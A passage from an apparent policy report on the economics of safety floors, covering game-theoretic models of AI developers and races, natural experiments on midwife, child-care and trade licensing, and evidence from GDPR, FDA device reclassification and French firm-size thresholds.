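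Laufer and colleagues found that weak floors could backfire when they applied to the specialist or to both firms, but never when they applied to the developer alone. The American frontier-model laws place their duties on developers, so they avoid this problem. A mild safety standard for clinics or banks that use AI, with no duty on the developer, could backfire.

### Floors as a commitment device

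The most attractive result is in the last row of the table, where a floor of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist doubles the product's safety and raises each firm's profit by a third. Since both firms gain, this raises the question of why they don't adopt these safety levels without a law.

Suppose they promise each other to reach these levels. Once the developer has spent its money and reached 0.5, the specialist does better by adding 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5. The product stops at 0.75, and the specialist earns 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer would earn 0.125, less than it did before the promise. It expects this, so it never invests. A law that binds both firms removes the temptation and makes the promise believable. Economists call such a law a commitment device because it helps people by removing options they would later be tempted to use.

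Laufer and colleagues point out that both firms would be willing to pay for such a rule, and suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. This explanation is more benign than a wish to raise rivals' costs.

A private contract might achieve the same result as a floor. The firms in the model can agree only on a percentage split of revenue. If they could also write a safety level into the contract and prove a breach in court, they would not need the law to commit them. A floor has an advantage when safety is too hard to specify in a contract or prove in court, but an official may then struggle to enforce the floor too. The official would also need to know something about both firms' costs to set the two levels well.

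### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

Tsoy reaches a more reassuring conclusion in a later paper. Tsoy considers a provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. AI lowers the agencies' costs, but the chatbot sometimes makes expensive mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. More safety training makes these mistakes rarer. The provider does its safety training first, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then add their own safety training before competing for customers.

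Each firm adds training data until one more unit would cost more than the accidents it would prevent. This sets the firm's target for total safety, and the firm makes up any shortfall left by the provider's data. The provider's general-purpose data is less useful to each firm than the firm's own data, but it benefits every firm.

Suppose there are ten firms, each with a target of 4 units, and n units of the provider's data are worth √n units to each firm. All data costs 1 per unit, and under a flat subscription fee the provider captures half of what each firm saves. The provider then earns 5√n from its data and spends n, so its profit is highest when √n is 2.5. Each firm then adds another 1.5 units to reach its target.

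A floor of 3 changes nothing here because the firms already reach 4. With a floor of 5, each firm adds 2.5 units instead of 1.5, while the provider does as much as before. If there are twenty firms, the provider earns more from every unit and supplies about 4.3 by itself, assuming that doubling the safety data halves accidents. A floor of 5 then leads it to supply all 5. Tsoy proves more generally that a floor on either the provider or the firms never reduces total safety investment if they all stay in the market.

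A strict floor reduces the gains from using AI, and beyond some point the firms go back to their old methods or the provider shuts down. In the model, a firm that drops the provider's AI causes no further AI accidents. In practice, it might switch to an open-weight model whose developer isn't subject to the floor. Tsoy considers open-weight models in an appendix, though without a floor. A firm using one would train it to the firm's own safety target, without a provider's help. In the twenty-firm example, it would reach a safety level of 4 instead of 4.3. The difference is small because these firms pay for their own accidents and so would keep investing in safety even without a law.

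### Which assumptions cause the disagreement

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and to its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. A small change to the earlier example suggests that how the developer is paid is enough to produce the difference.

In this model, replacing the revenue split with a flat fee stops safety floors from backfiring, even with the same single specialist and quadratic costs. The firms negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, dividing the remaining gains equally, and the specialist keeps all the sales revenue. Without a floor, the developer again invests 0.25. The specialist now gets the full benefit of any safety it adds, so it adds 0.5 and the product reaches 0.75. A floor on the specialist of 0.75 or less has no effect. With a higher floor, the developer invests a third of the required level, which is more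 than 0.25.

Under the revenue split, a developer that does less work raises the specialist's costs but still receives the same share of sales. Under the negotiated fee, that developer is paid less because its model is worse. Tsoy's firms also top up to a target with or without a law, whereas the specialist in the other model starts filling gaps only when the floor forces it to.

Tsoy's version therefore depends on customers being able to see how much safety work a developer has done before they agree on a price. If they can't, neglecting safety doesn't lower the developer's fee, and the developer can free-ride again. This is the same problem of asymmetric information, except that the uninformed buyer is a business. Requiring developers to disclose their safety work is also useful even if the public doesn't read the disclosures, because a specialist that knows how much safety work it is buying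 can bargain over it.

The models give different results on legal responsibility for the same reason. In the work of Laufer and colleagues, the outcome depends largely on which firm the regulator chooses to regulate. In Tsoy's model, shifting part of the existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider changes neither safety nor anyone's profit, because the provider charges a higher fee. Adding new liability can raise safety investment, or lower it if most of the added cost is unavoidable and makes the whole business less profitable.

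Tsoy's reassurance covers only part of what a safety floor is for. He assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough to deter everyone, so symbolic compliance cannot occur. He also leaves out catastrophic risks, the main concern of the American statutes, and studies smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Harm to strangers affects the decisions of firms in his model only to the extent that it damages their reputation or brings penalties.

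In an extension that counts harm to consumers, Tsoy finds that the best level of safety investment can fall. Safer AI is cheaper to use, so firms sell more of it. But some accidents happen no matter how much the model is trained, and if they are serious enough, the harm from increased use outweighs the benefit of lower risk per use.

### Strict rules for incumbents and looser ones for entrants

In the models so far, every firm at the same stage of production faces the same floor, but actual laws put heavier duties on large developers. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) asked how this difference affects a company that wants to enter the market.

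In the paper, the incumbent must meet a stricter safety requirement than the entrant, partly because the public watches it more closely and partly because some laws apply only above a computing threshold. Each company decides what share of its training examples to label with the most useful answer and what share to label with the safest one. The two answers sometimes conflict, as when a user asks for dangerous information, so labeling more examples with the safest answer makes the model less useful. Users choose whichever model performs best. The paper then calculates how many training examples the entrant needs to match the incumbent.

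If an incumbent with unlimited data faces stricter safety requirements than an entrant, the entrant can compete with a finite amount of data, which would otherwise be impossible. The incumbent's loss of performance grows with the square of the share it gives to safety, so raising that share from 10% to 20% makes the loss four times as large. In language models, error falls slowly as data grows, roughly in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.34. Under this scaling, an entrant that can tolerate four times the error needs only about one-sixtieth of the data.

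When the incumbent's data is limited, the entrant's advantage depends on how much data the incumbent has. If the incumbent has little, the entrant needs about as much. At larger scales, the entrant's requirement grows more slowly than the incumbent's data, so a tenfold increase for the incumbent raises the requirement less than sixfold. Eventually the requirement stops growing, because more data cannot make up for the performance that the incumbent gives up for safety.

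This is the reverse of the usual worry that floors protect incumbents. But the entrant gets in by being less safe, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of "a race to the bottom for safety". In the break-even formula, every customer who moves to the entrant adds to displacement, and the harm per unit, u, is by assumption higher at the entrant than at the incumbent. A coverage threshold can thus make a market both more competitive and less safe by moving customers to a less safe entrant.

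If the legislature also tightens the entrant's requirement, the advantage fades quickly. When the performance gap that the rules create between the two companies halves, the entrant needs between 8 and 15 times as much data, or more if the gap is already very small. If the requirements are identical and the incumbent has unlimited data, no amount of data is enough for the entrant.

Two of the assumptions matter a lot for AI laws. The first is that a safety rule hurts the incumbent only if it makes the incumbent's AI model less appealing to users. A rule that makes an AI model refuse more requests might do that, but a duty to publish a framework wouldn't. The second is that the theoretical model covers only the moment of entry. An entrant that did well under the American laws would eventually pass $500 million in revenue and take on the same duties as the firms it had overtaken.

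### Racing for a single prize

In the models above, a careful firm may earn less than a careless one, but both can stay in business. Race models instead assume that the first developer to reach a powerful technology takes most of the reward. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early and influential example.

Each team in their model has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which rules it out. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. A disaster is worth nothing to anyone. Enmity is how strongly a team prefers winning to seeing a rival win, and it ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

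When two teams know each other's skill, the leader can set its safety as high as its lead divided by the enmity and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, that level is 0.5. The laggard could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to it. A win by the leader at 0.5 is worth 40% of 0.5, or 0.2, to the laggard. So it lets the leader win, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

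A floor of 0.6 has very different effects on this race depending on which team it covers.

| Who must meet the floor | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| Leader only | Laggard | 0.3 | 70% |
| Laggard only | Leader | 0.9 | 10% |
| Both | Leader | 0.9 | 10% |

If the floor covers only the leader, the laggard can win by setting its safety level just below 0.3, which it prefers to losing. If the floor covers the laggard, the leader no longer has to fear a reckless rival and can use most of its advantage to be more cautious. In this example, a floor on the laggard alone works as well as a floor on both.

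A revenue threshold tends to do the opposite, since it covers the largest firms and exempts smaller or newer ones. Such a floor isn't always harmful. A requirement of 0.5 or less doesn't burden the leader, which is already that careful. With a requirement between 0.5 and 0.8, a laggard wins, and it is less safe than the leader would have been. Above 0.8, the leader is at such a disadvantage that the laggard can win while being fairly careful itself, and the chance of disaster drops below 50% again. The further ahead the leader is, the stricter the floor must be for the laggard to win. Regulators therefore need to know how close the nearest uncovered rival is, which they can't learn by counting uncovered developers.

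Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams and increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger can also rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A law that makes developers publish the results of capability tests could therefore increase the danger by showing how close the race is. Publishing how a developer secures its models or handles incidents reveals much less about its position in the race.

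### When regulating a race helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a race needs regulation. In its model, racers work through a series of rounds towards a large prize. Safe racers take precautions that reduce their payoff in each round, and they move at normal speed. Unsafe racers skip the precautions and move s times as fast, but run a risk p of a disaster that destroys everything they have gained. Racers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, rather than calculating the best one.

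When the prize is close, it matters far more than anything the racers earn along the way. Two safe racers split it. Two unsafe racers also split it and get there s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Racers as a group therefore do better with safety if

p > 1 − 1/s.

That doesn't mean they will choose it. An unsafe racer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and this possibility makes the unsafe strategy more attractive to copy. Safe conduct spreads only if

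p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a racer 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger to themselves is enough to deter racers from cutting corners, so a floor adds little. Below 33%, the racers as a group gain more from speed than they lose in disasters, so in this model a floor would reduce welfare. Regulation helps between the two thresholds, where racers cut corners although all of them would be better off if nobody did. At a risk of 60%, for instance, two unsafe racers each get 60% of what two safe ones would.

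Penalties that ignore these differences can do damage. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which reviews later work by Han and others, describes a version of the model in which the regulator always punishes unsafe conduct. This reduces unsafe conduct in the middle zone, but it also reduces beneficial innovation in the low-risk zone.

The 33% threshold is high for a technology whose failure could kill people because welfare in the model includes only the racers' own payoffs. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which racers share the damage from a disaster. The result for short races stayed the same, but that version still leaves out harm to people outside the race. If each disaster also caused harm to outsiders equal to ten times the racer's share of the prize, the threshold for preferring safety would fall from 33% to about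 3%. The racers' own incentives would not change, so regulation would help at any risk between 3% and 78%. For risks that fall mostly on the public, the model therefore supports a floor much more strongly than its published thresholds suggest.

In a long race, income from products along the way matters more than it does in a short one, and an unsafe developer that gets caught loses that income for the round. Safe strategies then usually win out, and the outcome depends most on how often unsafe conduct is discovered. Han and colleagues found cases in which less monitoring would improve welfare by permitting faster development, though here too their measure of welfare counts only the racers' payoffs. Developers that sell current models to fund the next ones are in something like a long race, unless they believe a decisive lead is near.

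*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) states that in short races, those who ignore safety can always take the prize from those who don't. This is the central fact for a safety floor that binds only some racers. Suppose a law makes one of two racers safe. If the other stays unsafe, it no longer has to share the prize, so its expected reward doubles. The floor does give it more reason to choose safety, because it could then share the prize with the covered racer, whereas a safe racer would have no chance against an unsafe rival. But at a speed advantage of 1.5, cutting corners still has the higher expected reward whenever its risk of disaster is below 67%, which is a high risk to rely on as a deterrent.

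A safety floor that covers only some developers is weaker when more teams are racing, because it is more likely that at least one is outside it. More teams also increase the need for a floor. Han and colleagues found that as the number of teams grows, there are more conditions under which safety would be better for everyone but doesn't prevail, and eventually none under which teams stay safe without regulation. With many teams, at least one is likely to cut corners, and in a short race that team wins.

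## Natural experiments in licensed services

In the race models, a floor fails when a team outside it wins. In licensed services such as midwifery and child care, the people outside the floor are mostly customers who can no longer find or afford a regulated provider. Economists have studied these services with natural experiments, which compare places or times where a rule changed with similar ones where it didn't. Such a study can show whether a floor lowered total harm only if it counts the people who stopped using the service as well as those who stayed, and few studies count both.

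### A first floor for midwives

Between 1900 and 1940, American states recorded an average of about 650 maternal deaths per 100,000 births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, a bacterial infection that attendants often spread with their hands. Early in this period, most women gave birth at home with a single attendant, a doctor or a midwife, and in most states anyone could work as a midwife.

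*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) examines what happened as states began to require licences. Anderson, Brown and colleagues had death records from before and after the law for 18 states. They compared the change in each state's death rate with changes elsewhere in the same years, adjusting for the state's population, other health laws, milk and water quality, and long-run trend.

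Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, or about 44 per 100,000 births. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 3% to 12%, but several checks support the result. Death rates did not begin to fall before the laws took effect. Deaths from tetanus, and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, stayed about the same, so a general improvement in hygiene is an unlikely explanation. Doctors and midwives sometimes hid maternal deaths under other headings on the death certificate, but deaths under those headings did not rise. The effect grew from around 6% in the first two years to at least 8% after five. Such growth can bias estimates of this type, but the bias usually makes the effect look too small.

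The death count covers every mother in the state, whoever attended her, so it would include any extra deaths from licensing pushing women towards more dangerous help. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If that share stayed the same and only midwives' clients benefited, their risk of death fell by about 18%.

There is little sign that the laws left women without a midwife. In census data, licensing was associated with about 12 more professional midwives per 100,000 women of childbearing age, compared with an average of 74, although the increase could be due to chance. Nobody counted the untrained neighbours and relatives who also delivered babies. They typically attended one or two births a year, while a licensed midwife attended four or five in the South and as many as 50 in some northern states, so a few more professionals could have replaced many amateurs.

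Even a low floor reduced deaths. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Mississippi judged applicants on qualities such as character, cleanliness and intelligence, with no exam. Laws this light reduced deaths by about 5%. The estimate for states that required graduation from a midwifery school is closer to 13%, but the data are also consistent with all the laws having worked equally well.

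The effect was about 9% in towns and under 4% in the countryside, where it might have been zero. This fits contemporary accounts of laxer enforcement in rural areas. The benefit was also concentrated in states with larger Black populations, where more mothers relied on midwives.

### Families priced out of child care

Child-care rules had a more visible downside. Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, followed individual American child-care centres and local markets over time, comparing each with itself as state rules changed. Regulation reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in richer ones. Poorer families may therefore lose their centre, and whether children are safer overall depends on where those families' children then spend the day.

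To study this question, Currie and Hotz (2001), in *Accidents Will Happen?*, matched state child-care rules to mothers' reports of injuries among 6,828 children aged 1 to 5, and to national death records for 1983 to 1998. They could study a change in the rules because 15 states introduced a high-school requirement for lead child-care staff between 1986 and 1991.

A June 2001 draft paper reports that requiring carers to have finished high school reduced the chance of an injury needing medical attention by 72%. The rule also prevented 7.8 of every 215 accidental deaths among children under five, excluding car passengers, or just under 4%. But only about a fifth of these deaths happened in child care, so if all the prevented deaths were there, the rule prevented 18% of accidental deaths in child care.

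The draft gives the death figures as rates per 100,000 children, which can't be right for a single year, because it also counts 2,260 accidental deaths in 1995 among children aged 1 to 4, or about 14 per 100,000. The ratio of 7.8 to 215 may still be sound if both figures contain the same error. The 72% figure is harder to accept, because the survey included children who weren't in day care, and a rule about child-care staff can do little to prevent injuries at home.

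The requirement credited with making care safer also changed between versions of the paper. In the January 2001 version, Currie and Hotz credited requiring carers to have training beyond high school. *Accidents will happen?*, the version published in 2004, credits education requirements for centre directors. Better-educated staff probably made care safer, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

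The evidence that regulation pushed some children out of regulated care is more consistent. The effect appears in both the June draft and the published version for education and inspection requirements, and in the draft for compulsory insurance. Children who left probably faced more danger. Currie and Hotz cite an estimate that 14.3 of every 100 children in day care have an injury needing medical attention each year, compared with 35 in the community at large. If a rule cut day-care injuries by 18% and the children who left faced the community rate, the break-even formula implies that total injuries would rise if more than 11% of children left. The real threshold is probably higher, because children spend only part of the week in day care, so this comparison overstates its safety.

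As with the mothers, the death records cover everyone, so the estimated fall in deaths already accounts for any extra deaths among children who lost their places. On that evidence, education requirements lowered total harm but put some children at greater risk. An inspection or insurance rule that raises fees without making centres much safer would have no such gain to offset the harm to children who lose their places. The January version reported mixed effects on injuries for rules other than training.

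### Households that do the work themselves

A higher price can also lead people to do a dangerous job themselves. The best-known example is Carroll and Gaston's *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* (1981). *Does occupational licensing protect the public?*, a summary of this research by the advocacy group Empower Mississippi, reports that electrocutions were more common where licensing had reduced the number of electricians. Where plumbers were scarcer, shops sold more plumbing supplies per house, which suggests that people were doing their own plumbing.

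This explanation is plausible, but a correlation across places can't establish it. A rural state may have few electricians because its customers live far apart, and more electrocutions because more people work near farm machinery and overhead lines. Legislators may also tighten licensing in response to a run of accidents. Tracking deaths before and after a change in the law, as was done for midwives, would separate these explanations much better.

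Two later studies examine whether regulation reduces injuries to electricians themselves. They are *Life, Limbs and Licensing*, published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and *Occupational Licensing and Injuries and Death in Construction* (2010), which also covers plumbers and uses national records from 1992 to 2007. Neither tests whether a householder who can't afford an electrician is more likely to be electrocuted, so the claim about amateur wiring still rests on the old correlation.

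### Tightening rules that already exist

Many trades are already licensed, so legislators often have to decide only whether to make the rules stricter. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of stricter rules using data from an American website where householders post jobs and professionals send quotes. They scored the strictness of state rules for 18 occupations and linked the scores to more than 900,000 requests. One standard deviation on their scale is roughly the difference between the rules for pest controllers in Oregon, who pay $206 and pass two exams, and those for plumbers in Rhode Island, who pay $737, pass two exams and need five years of experience.

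Each step was associated with 2.2% fewer quotes per job and 3.2% higher prices. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, prices rose by over 20%. Customers were no happier with the work and no more likely to use the site again. About 48% of hires led to a five-star review, and the data rule out an increase in that share of more than about one percentage point.

Customers paid little attention to licences. When a professional uploaded a licence, the site took about six days to check it and then displayed a badge. Professionals were no more likely to win a job once the badge appeared, but their chances jumped after their first review. In a separate survey of people who had recently bought home-improvement services, fewer than 1% put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing a provider. The version of the paper Farronato and colleagues published in 2024 adds some evidence that customers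 treat reviews and licences as substitutes.

The badge finding is more secure than the price finding, because how long the check took was close to random. The price finding compares states whose rules differ for many reasons, although detailed controls for the type of job barely changed it. Ratings are also a limited measure of safety. Farronato and colleagues point out that a customer may not learn until much later that a roofer ignored basic safety measures. They add that ratings probably leave out harm to other people, and that their data may be too limited to detect very rare but serious mistakes.

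Research that measures health directly has also found little benefit from stricter rules. Anderson and colleagues describe a study in which Kleiner and Kudrle compared the dental health of US Air Force recruits. Recruits from the states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no better teeth than the others, although there was evidence that strict licensing made basic dental work more expensive.

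More recent licences for midwives who aren't nurses have widened the choice of provider, mainly for women with low-risk pregnancies, whereas the early midwife licensing laws narrowed it. Kiser (2024) used birth records from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20% to 30% when states introduced these licences, with little evidence of any change in the health of mothers or babies.

### Why the results differ

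| Service | Before the rule | Could buyers judge safety? | Likely substitute | Whose outcomes the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives, 1900–1940 | No rules and a high death rate | Hardly | Untrained attendant or doctor | All mothers | Deaths fell 7–8% |
| Child care, 1983–1998 | Some rules | Partly | Informal care, probably riskier | All children | Education rules reduced deaths but priced some children out |
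| Electricians | Licensing of varying strictness | Hardly | Doing it yourself | The local population | More electrocutions where electricians were scarce; weak evidence |
| Home services online | Licensing of varying strictness | Workmanship yes, hidden dangers no | Not measured | Customers of one website | Prices rose 3%; ratings did not change |

The midwife laws had the most potential to help. Infection was killing large numbers of women, and attendants could prevent much of it at almost no cost by keeping their hands clean and limiting their use of instruments. Mothers could not easily tell which attendants were safer. Middle-class women increasingly chose doctors, even though contemporary studies found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives. By contrast, householders hiring a painter can read reviews and inspect the finished wall, so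 a licence adds little to what they already know.

The midwife laws could also do little harm. A woman who couldn't get a licensed midwife might turn to an untrained neighbour, but many women had relied on untrained attendants before the laws. By the break-even formula, many women could therefore have switched to untrained attendants before the laws increased overall risk. Licensing electricians can backfire more easily, because householders who do their own wiring are probably more dangerous than unlicensed electricians. Day care falls between these cases, since some of the alternatives are safe and others aren't, and poorer families have fewer to choose from.

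The effect of a requirement also depends on how much it costs to meet. A few hygiene lessons add little to a midwife's fee, but a child-care centre that must hire better-qualified staff pays higher wages every month and passes the expense on to parents. The child-care studies found both gains and losses because the rules that improved care also made it more expensive.

### What carries over to AI

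Like the early midwife laws, AI safety floors are the first rules in a largely unregulated market. The midwife evidence suggests that such rules can help even when they require little. But the nurses who trained midwives knew how infection spread and how to prevent it. California's SB 53 lets each developer choose its own precautions, so it can have a similar effect only if effective precautions exist and some developers are neglecting them.

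Higher prices are less likely to drive away AI users than day-care families. A day-care centre must recover the cost of better staff from a few dozen families, whereas a compliance bill of $5 million spread over 100 million users comes to five cents each. AI users are more likely to leave because of refusals and delayed releases. Leaving is also much easier for them, because they can switch to a developer in another country or download an open-weight model, while a family needs child care near home.

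Small exempt providers are also a bigger problem in AI than in midwifery. Texas exempted women who didn't practise midwifery as a profession or advertise, and Missouri exempted those who didn't charge. An untrained attendant who delivered one or two babies a year could harm only a few people, but a developer with little revenue can distribute a model to millions.

In all these services, most of the harm falls on the customer or the customer's family. Parents who lose their day-care centre still want their child to be safe, and will look for the safest alternative they can afford. But someone who leaves a covered AI developer because its model refused to help with a cyberattack wants to harm others, so the users who leave may be the most dangerous ones. The midwife and child-care studies cover no comparable group, so their results are a better guide to everyday mistakes that hurt the user,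 such as bad medical advice, than to deliberate misuse.

The methods don't transfer easily either. Anderson and colleagues had four decades of data on deaths from a common cause, yet they could only estimate the effect as between about 3% and 12%. A comparison of American states could perhaps detect a change in frequent injuries from AI, if someone recorded them and developers behaved differently from state to state. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, researchers have no state without the rule's effects to use as a comparison. Customer ratings would miss misuse, since a user who got help with a weapon would have no reason to complain.

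## Evidence on entry, market concentration and innovation

Child-care rules reduced the number of centres, and critics of AI safety floors expect the floors to reduce the number of developers, mainly because much compliance work costs a small firm about as much as it costs a large one.

Suppose a safety floor costs every developer $2 million a year plus 1% of revenue. If firms would otherwise keep 20% of revenue as profit, any firm with revenue below about $10.5 million would lose money. The fixed cost shuts small firms out, because the 1% charge alone would leave firms of every size profitable.

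New firms also have to pay for compliance before they know whether anyone will buy the product. If each entrant must spend $2 million on compliance before launch and one in ten succeeds, entrants together spend $20 million for every success. Investors will back them only if the one success can repay the investment in all ten.

A fall in the number of firms does not necessarily reduce innovation, and a change in either can accompany more safety or less. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which ranges from near 0 to 10,000. Ten equal firms give an index of 1,000. If two leave and the other eight share their customers equally, the index rises to 1,250, regardless of whether the two that left were the safest firms or the most dangerous.

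### Websites and their suppliers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers all firms that process the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firms are based, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often receive visitors' data. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, appearing each time as a user in France. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15%. About three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, so the law probably caused it.

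The large vendors lost least, and market concentration, as measured by the HHI, rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google.

Fixed compliance costs don't explain this, because the vendors stayed in the market but their customers dropped them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a site may prefer a large vendor because it has a better product or seems less of a legal risk. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased.

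By the end of 2018, vendor numbers and overall concentration had returned to about their levels before the law. Of the four largest types of vendor, only advertising was still more concentrated, by about 6%. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that they could safely add vendors again. Vendor use had also been growing for years before the law.

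The short-run effect on privacy was mixed. Fewer companies received each visitor's data, as the law intended, but Google and Facebook had a larger share of the remaining connections. The study did not measure innovation. It also did not measure how responsibly each vendor handled data, so it can't show whether websites had dropped the worst vendors or just the smallest.

### Missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps available fell by about a third during 2018, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47% after the GDPR took effect.

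The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of usage, so users lost little. The new apps that were never released matter more. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell by 44%, and the number reaching 100,000 fell by 40%. If the law caused these declines, it prevented successful apps almost as often as unsuccessful ones. This suggests that developers could not reliably predict success, since otherwise higher costs would have put off only the weakest ideas.

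Janßen and colleagues estimate that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by 32%. Their calculation removes apps at random, which slightly overstates the loss if developers have some idea of which apps will succeed. It also leaves out any privacy benefit that users don't notice.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute that the GDPR caused the disappearance of apps from Google's store. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. The decline began almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store lost about a tenth of its apps afterwards, compared with a third on Google's, and its losses had been similar before the GDPR.

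In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left Google's store, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps by developers from six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the law had worldwide effects. A worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same figures, so no comparison group can show whether the GDPR caused the exits.

The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because the number of new apps on Apple's store also halved. But the fall started before the GDPR took effect, which could reflect developers' foresight or a maturing market. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had built. The GDPR probably deterred some new apps, but 47% is best read as an upper estimate of the effect.

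Privacy improved a little. The share of new apps requesting at least one sensitive permission, such as location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, partly continuing an earlier trend. Apps that requested such permissions were also nearly twice as likely to leave in the quarter after the law took effect. A floor that removes the worst products would have this effect, but Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy rules.

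### Relaxing the rules for medical devices

Evidence on medical devices comes from lowering a safety floor rather than raising one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts device types into three classes. Class III devices generally need approval based on clinical evidence, which costs a firm about $75 million on average. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which costs about $24 million. Class I devices generally need little more than factory registration.

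Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class with similar types that it did not move. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and new products more than doubled. The number of first-time firms rose by 600%, from about one per decade for each device type to about seven. Firms with the least experience of FDA approval increased their product submissions by around 850%, and the most experienced firms by about 50%. The fixed-cost argument predicts this pattern.

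The safety effects of these moves are unclear. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries and deaths, but the preferred comparison suggests an increase in hospitalisations large enough to matter. The FDA initiated this move for only 12 device types, so the estimates are imprecise. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, described the adverse-event results in an earlier draft as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy.

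Moving devices from Class II to Class I increased the number of new firms by 72%, lowered the price of procedures using the devices by 32%, and reduced hospitalisations by between 61% and 71%. Rogers attributes the safety gain to lawsuits. Manufacturers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by pointing to their compliance with FDA rules, and they lost this defence when the FDA stopped reviewing their products.

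Two further findings suggest that the earlier safety gain came from stronger liability and that the lighter rules added nothing to safety by themselves. Safety improved most among large firms, which can't easily escape damages by going bankrupt. And when the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that had already lost the legal defence, safety did not change.

The age of the technology matters too. In Rogers's estimates, moving a device type from Class III to Class II made its reported problems more serious if the type was less than about 30 years old, and less serious if it was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. These cut-offs are rough, but it is plausible that testing before release reveals more when nobody yet knows how a product fails.

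The FDA chose device types that it already considered relatively safe, so these results don't apply to novel ones. According to the Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Ariel Stern of Harvard found that the first device of a new kind spends about 34% longer in the approval process than the next one, and that small firms are less likely to go first as a result.

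### French firms with 49 employees

A legislature can exempt small firms, but this gives them a reason to stay small. Many French labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. A firm of that size must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and report its employment contracts to the authorities every month.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally declines smoothly with size, but in France unusually many firms have 49 employees and unusually few have slightly more. About 12% of firms with 49 employees still had exactly 49 a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47. Firms just below the 50-employee threshold were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some would have grown if the threshold did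 not exist.

The rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Nearly all of this cost grows with the number of workers, so the usual argument about fixed costs does not hold here. The estimated fixed cost is slightly negative, perhaps because the required record-keeping helps firms run more efficiently. Small firms gain the most, because they avoid the rules and pay lower wages when regulated firms hire less. The cost to the economy is between 1.3% and 3.4% of GDP, depending on how freely wages can fall.

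*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) estimates that the same threshold lowers total innovation by about 5.4%. A firm with 49 employees has less reason to improve its product if the extra sales would push it over the threshold. The loss is confined to incremental improvements, since a breakthrough is worth enough to justify the cost of crossing. The estimate covers only the loss of innovation, and a full assessment would also need to count any accidents that the health and safety committees prevented.

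### Mid-sized firms pay most

If compliance costs were mostly fixed, the smallest firms would spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, tested this using a survey of about 1.2 million American workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely they related to regulation, then estimated the share of each firm's wage bill spent on regulation-related tasks.

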